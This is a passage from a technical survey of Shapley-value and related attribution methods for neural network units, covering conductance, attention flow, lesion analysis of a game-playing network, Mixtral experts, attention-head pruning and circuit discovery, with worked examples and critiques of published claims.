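Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, use the same game and much the same estimator to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do an old task as it learns a new one. After each task, they score all the filters of a ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers. They then freeze the weights of a fixed share of the highest-ranked filters across the whole network and train the rest on the next task.

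In one test, the network learns ImageNet's 1,000 categories in ten batches and must then choose among all of them. The Shapley method's final accuracy is 41.30% in one table and 39.42% in another. The next-best method that stores no old images reached 38.42%, so the lead is either about 3 points or 1 point. When the network is told which batch an image comes from, the Shapley method reaches 57.82% and the other method 51.36%. The Shapley method then loses no accuracy on earlier batches, while the other method loses some.

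The Shapley method doesn't forget because it freezes the weights. WSN, a rival method, also freezes a subnetwork for each task and doesn't forget. But on CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, WSN reached 64.00% and the Shapley method 79.76% with the same share of the network available for each task. Vahedifar and colleagues attribute this gap to the Shapley ranking.

Even if they are right, the gap isn't evidence for pooling, because an analyst could also rank filters by Shapley value within each layer. A within-layer ranking would freeze the same share of every layer, whereas a network-wide ranking could freeze more of some layers than others. If the top filters cluster in early layers, as they did in Inception-v3, those layers could run out of trainable filters first.

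### Conductance

Conductance scores one layer at a time. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, built it from integrated gradients. As the inputs move from their reference values r to their actual values x, conductance measures how much of the change in the output F passes through a hidden unit h:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{h}=\sum_i (x_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

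The derivatives are taken at the input r + t(x − r). Computing them for each input separately was slow, and Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. Since each input moves at the constant rate x_i − r_i, we can replace that factor with the derivative of the input with respect to t and move the sum inside the integral. By the chain rule, the sum is then just the rate at which h itself changes:

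$$\mathrm{Cond}^{h}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{dt}\,dt$$

This is integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along the curved path the layer follows as the inputs move. Shrikumar and colleagues call their version neuron integrated gradients. To compute it, one runs the network at a series of points along the path, multiplies each unit's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous point, and adds up the results.

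If we sum the second formula over a whole layer, the integrand becomes the rate of change of F, so the scores add up to F(x) − F(r). This holds for any layer that every path from input to output passes through. It fails if a connection skips the layer, unless the analyst counts that connection as part of the layer.

In a chain, each unit therefore gets the full output change, however long the chain is. Scores within a layer can be added, as Dhamdhere and colleagues do when they sum over a filter's neurons to score the filter. But adding scores across ten layers would count the same output change ten times.

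When the four-unit network computes the OR as min(1, x1 + x2) and the AND as ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), h1 gets 1/3 of the credit and h2 gets 2/3. Each got 1/2 on the straight path. The share for h2 is larger here because h2 accounts for the rest of the change once h1 is fully on.

### Testing the layer scores

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image network with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 images, they removed filters in order of conductance until the predicted category changed. They had to remove 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16. Ghorbani and Zou had found that a small set of filters was critical to overall accuracy, so two quite different scoring rules both led to small sets of critical filters. But in a text classifier that Dhamdhere and colleagues also studied, a relatively large number of filters influenced each prediction.

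Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether the scores predict the effect of turning off only part of a layer. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, they took the 10% of a layer's neurons furthest from their reference activations, reset them to those activations, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 256 for neuron integrated gradients and 146 for DeepLIFT, an older method that traces differences from the reference through the network by fixed rules. Multiplying each neuron's gradient by its change gave an error of 255. Scores that add up correctly for a whole layer are evidently not always accurate for part of it.

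Ghorbani and Zou had to remove about twice as many filters to reduce Inception-v3 to chance accuracy when they ranked filters by conductance instead of by their own Neuron Shapley scores. They used 100 images to compute conductance and drew their Shapley batches from 25,000, which could explain part of the gap. But when both methods used 25 images of carousels, removing the top 20 filters cut accuracy on carousels to 40% with conductance and to 8% with Neuron Shapley.

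This is good evidence that Neuron Shapley is better at finding filters to remove, but weak evidence for treating filters from all layers as players in one game, because the methods also differ in other ways. Neuron Shapley averages drops in accuracy after mean ablation, and the test measures the same kind of drop. Conductance uses no ablation and explains the score of a single category.

### One layer's coalitions in a network-wide ranking

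In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues define a neuron's Shapley value using only coalitions within its own layer and approximate it with integrated gradients from a reference of zero. But they then rank the neurons of all layers together, which they argue is fair because each layer's scores add up to the whole change in output.

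This argument has two problems. Even if every layer has the same total, a layer with 1,000 neurons divides it among ten times as many players as a layer with 100, so a single ranking tends to favor narrow layers. The totals can also differ, because each is the change in output when that layer is set to zero, and later layers can still produce an output from their own constant terms.

Their better argument for keeping coalitions within a layer is that removing units upstream can switch on a neuron that is at zero on the explained input, whereas their rule always gives such a neuron zero credit. They observed neurons switching on in methods that prune a network down to a small set of neurons. In one deliberately bad pruning method, about 69% of the neurons in the final set had originally been at zero.

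A small made-up network shows how much this can matter. Let a be 1, let a′ be a copy of a, let b = ReLU(1 − a), and let the output be a′ + b. On this input, b is 0 and the output is 1. If a were 0, b would be 1 and the output would still be 1.

| Players and reference | a | a′ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time, absent units at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conductance, with a starting at 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
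| All three units, absent units at 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the two layers have totals of 0 and 1. Each of the three scores for b makes sense, because b contributes nothing now, would have contributed 1 if a had been 0, and can stand in for the other route when an experimenter removes a. McGrath and colleagues found this last kind of compensation in a language model, so an analyst who wants to find backups has a reason to pool layers.

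### Attention flow

A similar question about players and layers led to a dispute over transformers. An attention weight is the share of a position's attention that goes to another position. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention flow, which treats these weights as the capacities of pipes between positions in successive layers and uses a maximum-flow algorithm to find how much could flow between an input token and a position in a later layer. They also describe attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers.

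Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, claim that the flow through each token is its Shapley value if all the players are in the same layer. They define v(S) as the flow that remains when only the players in S can carry flow. They calculate the maximum flow once, for the whole network, and argue that blocking one player removes exactly that player's flow and leaves the others' unchanged, because players in the same layer aren't connected to each other. They exclude players from different layers because the same flow would pass through both and be counted twice.

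Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, replied that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity later in the network. In their counterexample, two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third node, which can pass on only 0.5. If we recalculate the maximum flow for every coalition, v is 0 with neither token, 0.5 with either one alone, and 0.5 with both. This is the OR game with its values halved, so each token's Shapley value is 0.25.

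| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, with the flow recalculated | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One maximum flow for the whole network | anything from 0 to 0.5 | the rest | 0.5 |
| A separate maximum flow for each token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A maximum-flow algorithm may send all 0.5 through token 1, which breaks the symmetry axiom. Token 2 then gets zero flow even though it could carry all 0.5. This undermines one use that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest, which is to conclude from the null-player axiom that a token with zero flow in some layer has no more information to offer there.

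Units in the same layer can interact. In the four-unit network, h1 and h2 share a layer and have no connection, but the AND above them is on only when both are on. Players are independent only if the downstream effect of each doesn't depend on the others.

### The repaired claim

Metzger and colleagues prove the version in the last row of the table. They calculate a separate maximum flow for each token, with no other token sending anything, and define v(S) as the sum of these flows for the tokens in S. In the counterexample, this makes v equal 1.0 for both tokens together, although the network can carry only 0.5, so v is no longer the flow through the network.

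Metzger and colleagues call the result trivial. Any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of some game, namely the one in which a coalition is worth the sum of its members' numbers. Calling a score a Shapley value is therefore informative only if somebody has chosen the value function v for an independent reason.

The same observation contradicts two other results of Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, which state that, except in degenerate cases, attention weights and leave-one-out scores are not the Shapley values of any game. In a game where one player always adds 0.3 and the other always adds 0.7, these amounts are both the leave-one-out scores and the Shapley values. Their proofs do show that attention weights and leave-one-out scores differ from the Shapley values of particular games.

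For a model that reads its answer from one position, attention rollout is itself a maximum flow. The attention weights into any position add up to 1, so no flow into the final position can exceed 1, and rollout reaches that limit without exceeding the capacity of any connection. By the argument that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give for attention flow, rollout would also produce Shapley values, although they say it can't.

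### Making the flow unique

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) report in *Generalized Attention Flow* that maximum flows in these networks are often not unique. Reversing all the arrows gives an equivalent problem with the same total flow, but an algorithm may return different token scores. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a barrier term that penalizes flows close to any pipe's limits, which leaves exactly one best flow. They claim that the resulting scores are Shapley values.

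In the symmetric counterexample, the barrier gives each token 0.25 as the barrier's weight shrinks to zero, which matches the recalculated game. The two methods don't always agree. Suppose the tokens can send 0.8 and 0.2 to a node that can pass on only 0.6. With the flow recalculated, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.1. A standard logarithmic barrier gives about 0.47 and 0.13 if the graph includes a wide pipe from a common source to each token, as the paper's does. Removing those source pipes, which don't limit the flow, changes the split to about 0.49 and 0.11. The barrier adds a penalty for every pipe, so even a unique flow can depend on how the analyst draws the graph.

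All these versions divide up attention rather than the prediction. For a model that reads from one position, the total flow is always 1, so it can't reflect the model's confidence, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think it does. Metzger and colleagues also note that flow leaves out the MLPs. In one of their examples, RoBERTa, a language model they applied to sentiment, gave "John is a good killer" an 89% probability of being negative. When they added a smiling emoji, that probability fell to 10% and the model classified the sentence as positive. The flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word and gave the emoji little credit.

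## A small game-playing network: crediting units or crediting connections

The players in a network-wide game can be filters, neurons or the connections between neurons, and scoring connections can give a different result from scoring neurons about which part of a network matters. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, scored one small game-playing network both ways. Cutting a single connection ruined the network's performance, but removing the neuron that the connection belonged to, along with all its other connections, did no harm.

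### From brain lesions to Shapley values

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged, but this can mislead. In the Sprague effect, a second lesion partly or completely restores behavior that the first disrupted. Fakhar and Hilgetag also describe an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time. Some transistors seemed to matter only for particular games, but Jonas and Kording called this result "grossly misleading" because a transistor performs a simple function that isn't specific to any game.

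*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) to learn from many lesions at once. The players are parts of a brain or network, and removing a player means lesioning it. Keinan and colleagues tested MSA on a neurophysiological model and on data from reversible deactivation experiments.

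### The network and its lesions

Fakhar and Hilgetag's network plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It has 51 connections and 19 neurons: 12 inputs labeled with negative numbers, six outputs that each stand for an action, and one hidden neuron. The inputs receive compressed versions of two screen images. An evolutionary algorithm set both the wiring and the weights, and it allowed loops.

The value function is the game score. The intact network averages 337 points, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a human player. When the network received noise instead of the screen, it still scored 175.

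Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned a connection by making it pass on zero, and a neuron by cutting every connection into and out of it. They first lesioned each neuron and each connection alone, with 512 sets of 16 games per lesion. Then they estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which required about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

| Players | One lesion at a time | Shapley values |
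|---|---|---|
| Neurons | −1 and −9 most important, 4 and −5 harmful | 0 most important, −4 harmful |
| Connections | 0→0 most important, −1→4 and −9→2 also important | 0→0 most important, then −1→4; −4→0 harmful |

They write that the Shapley values add up to 337. But as with Ghorbani and Zou's face classifier, the total is only the performance above that of a fully lesioned network. A fully lesioned network may still earn points, since this network scored 175 on noise.

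In the Shapley column, the most important connection belongs to the most important neuron, and the harmful connection starts at the harmful neuron. Fakhar and Hilgetag prefer this ranking and call the single-lesion results biased. Those results are accurate, but they cover only the removal of one neuron or connection from the intact network. Removing neuron 0 this way does no harm, while its Shapley value averages this case with many others in which more of the network is missing.

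They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Larger changes were associated with lower game scores, but not with higher Shapley values. Two measurements based on single lesions can therefore agree without showing what happens when several parts fail together.

### Why a larger lesion did less damage

Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Input −4 drives it, and its connection to itself, 0→0, inhibits it. If the experimenter cuts this loop, the network chooses "no action" too often and the player stands still. If the experimenter also cuts −4→0, neuron 0 no longer receives the drive and the network plays normally again. Removing neuron 0 cuts both connections, so it doesn't impair play either. This recovery after a second cut is a Sprague effect, which Fakhar and Hilgetag found in a network that couldn't learn or adapt during the experiment.

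They also measured the interaction between each pair of connections. They merged the two into one player and subtracted the credit that each connection gets when the other is cut:

$$I_{ij}=\phi_{\{ij\}}-\phi_i(j\text{ cut})-\phi_j(i\text{ cut})=\sum_{T\ni i,j}\frac{d(T)}{|T|-1}$$

The second form follows from the dividend formula. A positive result means the two connections achieve more together than separately, and a negative result means they overlap. The pair 0→0 and −4→0 had the strongest positive interaction. The other results are less certain, because Fakhar and Hilgetag used only 100 orders for this calculation and kept only interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary.

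### How neuron scores relate to connection scores

Because a neuron lesion is just a set of connection lesions, we can derive the exact relation between the two games. A coalition of neurons keeps exactly those connections whose ends are both in the coalition. Let A be a set of connections with dividend d(A), and let n_A be the number of neurons that these connections touch. Then

$$\phi_{\text{connection }e}=\sum_{A\ni e}\frac{d(A)}{|A|},\qquad \phi_{\text{neuron }i}=\sum_{A\text{ touching }i}\frac{d(A)}{n_A}$$

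Both games divide the same total. The connection game shares each joint effect equally among the connections that produce it, while the neuron game shares it equally among the neurons at the ends of those connections. So we can't, in general, calculate a neuron's credit from the credits of its connections, because those credits don't show which connections acted together.

In a simplified version of the mechanism, two connections get nonzero credit while the neurons they link get none. Suppose the network plays (v = 1) unless −4→0 is intact and 0→0 is cut, in which case it freezes (v = 0). If −4→0 joins first, it causes a freeze, which 0→0 then ends. If 0→0 joins first, nothing changes at either step. So 0→0 gets 1/2 and −4→0 gets −1/2. With neurons as the players, neurons 0 and −4 both get zero because neuron 0 always comes with its loop, so no coalition freezes.

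This simplified game reproduces the single-lesion results for neuron 0 and the signs of the two connection scores. It doesn't explain why neuron 0 has the highest Shapley value or why neuron −4 has a negative one. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the importance of neuron 0 to its loop, but no neuron lesion removes the loop while leaving the input from −4 in place, so neuron 0's credit must come from something else.

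One possibility is the neuron's bias, a constant that it adds to its input. A lesion cuts the neuron's connections but appears to leave the bias, so a lesioned neuron 0 still produces a fixed output. If the other output neurons are lesioned too, "no action" could still win, and an intact neuron 0 whose loop suppresses it would then be better than a lesioned one. This is a guess, but someone could check it using Fakhar and Hilgetag's published code and data. Their paper plots the individual scores but doesn't list them in the text, so the comparison here covers only ranks and signs.

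The reference value could matter as well. Neuron 0 takes the largest of its inputs instead of their sum. If a cut connection passes on zero, as the paper describes, that zero can be the largest input and determine the neuron's output.

Neuron 4 shows a similar mismatch under single lesions. Cutting its input −1→4 did serious damage, but removing neuron 4 with all its connections improved the score.

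Fakhar and Hilgetag didn't try a finer unit than a connection, such as the loop's message at a single time step. The loop carries a separate message at every time step, and a lesion cuts them all at once. By the merging rule, scoring the time steps separately could also change the credit of the other connections.

### Hubs in small perceptrons

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues applied MSA to three larger kinds of network. The simplest were perceptrons with one hidden layer, trained to recognize handwritten digits. The players were the hidden neurons, and each network had between 5 and 200. Lesioning a neuron set its activation to zero, and v was accuracy, both overall and for each digit.

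They trained each network with L1 regularization, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, with L2 regularization, which penalizes their squares, or with neither, and repeated each setup ten times. With 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 highest-scoring ones reduced the regularized networks to chance but left the unregularized network with 50% accuracy. Removing the other 160 didn't change the regularized networks' accuracy and slightly lowered the unregularized network's. In a network of 100 neurons with L1 regularization, a few hubs contributed to many digits and most other neurons contributed very little.

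Like the removal tests for Neuron Shapley, these results don't depend on the Shapley formula, and they are good evidence that regularization really concentrates the computation in fewer neurons. The paper's summary measure is more sensitive to the choice of units. It is the entropy of the squared credits, scaled so that 1 means an even spread over all N neurons:

$$D=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\phi_i^2}{\sum_j\phi_j^2}$$

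Dixit and colleagues found that D falls as networks get wider, especially with regularization. Part of this fall could come from how D is scaled. If 50 neurons share all the credit equally, D is 1 in a network of 50 neurons and 0.74 in a network of 200. D also depends on how the neurons are divided. If one neuron out of 100 has all the credit, D is 0, and splitting that neuron into two identical halves raises D to 0.15 without changing the network's output.

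The study scored individual neurons, but not individual connections or whole layers. In unregularized networks with about 50 hidden neurons, a neuron's credit had almost no correlation with the average absolute size of its weights, so large weights are not a reliable substitute for scoring the connections.

### Filters in an image generator

The second network generates faces. Its 1,987 filters were the players, and lesioning a filter set its output to zero. The value v was the images themselves, so each filter received a separate credit for every pixel of 32 faces. Dixit and colleagues call such a map of credits a Shapley mode. Because Shapley values are linear, computing a mode is the same as computing an ordinary Shapley value for each pixel.

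Filters in the first layer affected large facial features, while those in later layers affected edges and textures. The three filters in the last layer produced red, green and blue. Dixit and colleagues then grouped filters with similar maps and removed whole groups from the intact network. Removing a group for brown hair turned a face blond, and removing a group for teeth closed an open smile. When they removed the eye and teeth groups together, the smile closed but a dark shape appeared around the eyes.

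The groups are a coarser unit, but Dixit and colleagues formed them after the scoring. They tested what happens when one group is missing but didn't calculate Shapley values for the groups.

### Experts in Mixtral

Their largest network was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 47 billion parameters (Dixit and colleagues give 56 billion). Each of its 32 layers has eight experts in place of a single MLP (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). For every token, a small network called a router picks two of the eight and combines their outputs.

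The 256 experts were the players, and the attention heads always stayed on. Dixit and colleagues used the version trained to follow instructions, with its weights compressed to 4 bits. A lesion left out an expert's contribution. They sampled 1,000 orders, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor, and scored the experts on nine tasks:

- addition and subtraction of 7-digit numbers and multiplication of 4-digit numbers, with 30 problems each
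- identifying the language of 15 sentences in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish
- naming the capitals of 30 countries (20 in the results section)

In layers 0 to 5, the experts' scores were highly correlated across all nine tasks. In layers 6 to 31, they were still highly correlated between tasks of the same kind, such as addition and subtraction, but much less so between different kinds.

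The results support the claim that some experts matter more for identifying languages than for arithmetic or capitals. They don't link any expert to French or German alone, though the abstract describes the results as exposing "language-specific experts". The high correlations between the five language tasks suggest that these tasks mostly rely on the same experts.

Jiang and colleagues had looked for specialization by counting how often the router picks each expert. In the three layers they examined, they found no obvious pattern by topic, and the router made similar choices for biology and philosophy texts. The two results are compatible, because how often the router uses an expert doesn't show how much the answer depends on it. The tasks also differ in format, so an expert that handles strings of digits could look like an arithmetic expert.

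Whether a score measures usage or performance also matters for newer Shapley methods. In *SHAPE*, Zhang (2026) defines the value of a set of experts as the number of times the router picks exactly that set, and scores each layer separately with a Shapley-style approximation. The method needs no lesions, but a critical expert that the router rarely picks could in principle score low. Zhang still reports competitive accuracy on three other models after removing 20% or 40% of their experts.

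Dixit and colleagues averaged the expert scores in each layer and concluded that arithmetic relies heavily on the middle layers, while capitals rely on the first and last. They didn't treat the layers themselves as players, which, by the merging rule, could rank the layers differently. They didn't treat neurons as players either. Mixtral's experts contain about 3.7 million hidden neurons, far too many for a method that took nine days with 256 players.

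### One expert, or one weight

One expert, number 3 in layer 1 (counting from zero), had a very high score on every kind of task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found the same expert without Shapley values, by looking for experts with extreme outputs that later layers carry forward. This expert's largest output was 5,600, and the next-largest from any expert was 302. When they skipped it in the original version of Mixtral, average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell from 67.8% to 49.4%. Skipping a random expert had almost no effect. This expert's importance therefore doesn't depend on the Shapley formula or on Dixit and colleagues' choice of tasks.

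Su and colleagues also suggest why it matters for every task. In another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router strongly favors similar experts for the first token of a text. These experts' extreme outputs make that token an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of the attention from later tokens, and the sink disappears without them.

They then tested a much finer unit, the individual weight. In Qwen3, each expert's output matrix has about 1.6 million weights, and removing one from each of three such experts made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text. Removing a few weights from two models without experts had the same effect. They didn't repeat this test on Mixtral, so it isn't known whether expert 3 also depends on so few weights.

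*Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (2025) compares the neurons within Mixtral's experts, using the similarity of their weights, not their effect on the output. The experts are clearly distinct in early layers, but in deeper layers similar neurons occur in different experts. The paper concludes that comparing whole experts isn't enough to decide which ones an engineer can safely merge.

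## Transformer components: heads, their inputs, edges and paths

Researchers can score units of a transformer that are much smaller than an expert: attention heads, the query, key and value inside a head, or the edges that carry messages between components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, thousands of edges and trillions of paths. Researchers have calculated Shapley values for whole heads and for the inputs of single heads, but they usually score edges with gradients or by testing them one at a time. So when they compare coarse and fine units, they are often also comparing two scoring methods.

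### Whole heads

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied the estimator of Ghorbani and Zou to XLM-R Base, a multilingual model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They trained it on English examples only, for two tasks: deciding whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and labeling parts of speech. They then looked for heads that lower accuracy in other languages.

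The 144 heads were the players. A gate multiplied each head's output by 1 or 0, so the reference value was zero. The MLPs stayed on in every coalition. A coalition's value was its accuracy on 512 examples in one language minus the accuracy with every head off, so each language had its own set of credits.

The estimator removes heads in a random order but stops when fewer than half remain. This changes what the score measures. In an ordinary Shapley calculation, the share of other heads that are on when a head joins is anywhere from none to all. With the halfway stop, it is between a half and all. If there are many heads, a set T then contributes to each member's score not d(T)/|T| but d(T) times

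$$2\int_{1/2}^{1}t^{|T|-1}\,dt=\frac{2\,(1-2^{-|T|})}{|T|}$$

For a pair, this weight is 3/4 instead of 1/2. If the output needs both heads, each gets 3/4, and if either is enough, each gets 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. Both scores halve if the estimator counts skipped heads as zero. The Shapley value gives each head 1/2 in both cases. The truncated score therefore gives more credit to heads that need partners than to heads that have backups, and the credits no longer have to add up to the total. Held and Yang chose the stopping point to emphasize nearly complete networks, which suits someone who plans to remove only a few heads.

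They removed every head whose score was clearly negative and didn't retrain the model. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Task and language | Heads removed | Before | After | Same number of random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, English | 4 | 84.1 | 85.1 | 81.5 |
| Sentence pairs, Chinese | 9 | 73.5 | 77.2 | 70.8 |
| Sentence pairs, Swahili | 5 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 63.5 |
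| Parts of speech, Urdu | 4 | 67.3 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| Parts of speech, Chinese | 18 | 50.2 | 62.6 | 55.3 |

On the sentence-pair task, the average gain over 15 languages was 1.59 points. On part-of-speech tagging, 6 of 13 languages improved, and the other 7 had no clearly negative heads. Random removal raised accuracy by 5 points in the last row, although Held and Yang write that it has no effect or does harm. About two fifths of the largest gain therefore came from removing 18 heads, regardless of which ones.

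One head, the fifth in layer 6, had a positive score for Swahili and a strongly negative score for the other 14 languages. When Held and Yang used only the English scores to choose which heads to remove, most other languages gained about as much as they did with their own scores. This is probably in large part because this head was among those removed. As in the earlier removal tests, these gains don't depend on the Shapley formula. But removing a whole head also removes anything useful it does, and nobody scored smaller parts of this head.

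They also compared rankings by removing heads one after another. At 44% of the model's capacity, the truncated scores beat a gradient-based ranking by 12.2 points and ordinary sampled Shapley values by 15.1. The truncated version also used a bandit method, so its advantage over ordinary Shapley values could come from less sampling noise or from its emphasis on nearly complete networks. It took about 100 times as much computation as the gradient-based ranking.

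### Query, key and value as players

A head's output depends on its queries, keys and values, so a Shapley calculation inside a single head needs only eight coalitions. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, use two prompts, such as a clean one, "The capital of France is", and a corrupted one, "The capital of Italy is". A player that is on uses its activations from the clean prompt, and a player that is off uses those from the corrupted prompt. If S with a subscript is the head's score when only the listed players are on, the query's credit is

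$$\phi_Q=\tfrac13\,[S_Q-S_\varnothing]+\tfrac16\,[S_{QK}-S_K]+\tfrac16\,[S_{QV}-S_V]+\tfrac13\,[S_{QKV}-S_{KV}]$$

The query joins first in two of the six orders and last in two. In the other two it joins second, once after the key and once after the value. The formulas for the key and the value have the same form, and the three credits add up to the difference between the all-clean and all-corrupted results.

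Saurez and colleagues run "Paris" and "Rome" through the model separately and take the difference between their last-layer vectors as a direction. The score S measures how far the head's output moves along this direction between the two prompts, rather than measuring the model's output. A head can therefore score high even if a later component cancels what the head wrote.

Credit also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. In the first layer, the query at the last position depends only on the last token and its position. If the clean and corrupted prompts have the same length and both end in "is", this query is identical in both, so it is a null player and gets zero credit, even though the head needs it to compute its attention weights.

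The choice of units also changes Shapley credit inside a head. If a head writes the right answer only when its query, key and value inputs are all clean, each input gets 1/3 of the credit. Merging the query and key, which together determine where the head attends, lowers their combined credit from 2/3 to 1/2, as merging any two players does in a three-player AND.

Saurez and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test. Given "After Mary and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a bottle to", the model should continue with "Mary". Among 15 heads that earlier work had identified as critical, the query got most of the credit in heads that copy a name to the output, and the key got most in heads that control where other heads attend. They conclude that a head's role predicts how credit is split among its inputs. All the heads were scored at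 the same grain with the same kind of reference, so neither choice can explain the differences between heads.

### From head inputs to edges

The three credits also serve as weights for the edges into a head. For each channel, Saurez and colleagues calculate the share R that an earlier component i contributed to the relevant signal at head j. Scaling the Shapley credits to add up to 1, and writing T for a component's total importance, the credit on the edge is

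$$E_{i\to j}=T_j\left(\hat\phi_Q R^{Q}_{i\to j}+\hat\phi_K R^{K}_{i\to j}+\hat\phi_V R^{V}_{i\to j}\right)$$

The shares in each channel add up to 1 over all senders, so the credits on the edges into j add up to j's total importance. If a sender's total importance is its direct effect plus the credit on its outgoing edges, credit is conserved at every head, much as in Shapley Flow. The published pseudocode multiplies by T a second time, which would break this conservation. Unlike Shapley Flow, the method divides credit among senders in proportion to their contributions, without averaging over orders. It also ignores earlier token positions and the normalization step before each head.

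They compared the resulting circuits with those found by two gradient methods. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in a sender's output by the gradient at the receiver. EAP-IG averages that gradient along a path between the corrupted and clean prompts. The table shows the distance between a circuit's performance and the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, where 0 means they match. SVA stands for subject–verb agreement.

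| Model | Task | Circuit Fingerprints | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 small | SVA | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SVA | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | IOI | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OPT-1.3B | SVA | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The circuits preserve the behavior nearly as well as those found with gradients. But the test doesn't compare the selected edges with edges known to be correct. Saurez and colleagues also didn't try equal weights for the query, key and value, so the table doesn't show whether the Shapley step helps.

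### A score that stops at pairs

A layer of 12 heads has 4,096 coalitions. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, reduces the work by keeping only the dividends of single heads and pairs:

$$\phi_i\approx d(\{i\})+\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}d(\{i,j\})$$

The truncated score leaves out every joint effect of three or more heads. By the merging rule, it gives the same group totals for any grouping, but only because it omits these effects.

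The omitted terms can be larger than the ones that remain. In an OR of 12 heads, each head's Shapley value is 1/12. A head alone has a dividend of 1, and each of the 11 pairs containing it has a dividend of −1, so its score truncated at pairs is 1 − 11/2 = −4.5.

Bouchaffra's measurements closely resemble this OR. The value function is the joint entropy of the heads' attention, not the model's output. For each of 500 math problems, the method records the positions a head attends to most strongly. Entropy measures how much these records vary across the problems. In the first layer of BERT, an older language model, nearly every pair of heads shares 6.215 units of information.

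That number is the natural logarithm of 500, the largest entropy that 500 examples can have. A head reaches it if its record is different for every problem. Two such heads always appear completely redundant, because either record is enough to identify the problem. Any group of such heads therefore has the same entropy as one of them. So the game is probably an OR multiplied by 6.215, and the apparent redundancy is weak evidence about what the heads do.

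The one GPT-2 triple that Bouchaffra quotes also fits this interpretation. Its dividend is about −5.4, while the dividends of the pairs in that layer range from 5.4 to 6.2. The triple is about as large in magnitude as the pairs, and each head belongs to 55 triples but only 11 pairs, so leaving out the triples is not a small change.

If v is joint entropy, overlap between two heads should give a negative dividend, as in the OR, but Bouchaffra adds the overlap to the head's own entropy instead of subtracting it. When nearly all heads are at the maximum, the resulting score is about 6.5 times the head's own entropy and contains almost no information about interactions.

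The pruning results are still useful. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. At removal rates up to about 12%, random removal sometimes did better. The advantage over random removal may just mean that heads with less varied attention are safer to remove.

### Heads against neurons

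Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) introduce CircuitKIT, a software library, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It can score the same model at two levels of detail, with either whole heads and MLPs (nodes) or much smaller units, called neurons in the library, as the players. The scores in this comparison are EAP and EAP-IG gradient scores, not Shapley values.

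They scored the units of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI at each grain, kept the top 70% and tested the resulting circuits in two ways. The patching test gives the units outside the circuit their activations from the corrupted prompt, and the circuit-only test sets their outputs to zero. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the corrupted prompt.

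| Method and grain | Units kept | Patching | Circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, nodes | 371 of 528 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| EAP-IG, neurons | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| EAP, nodes | 371 of 528 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| EAP, neurons | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 0.89 | −0.35 |

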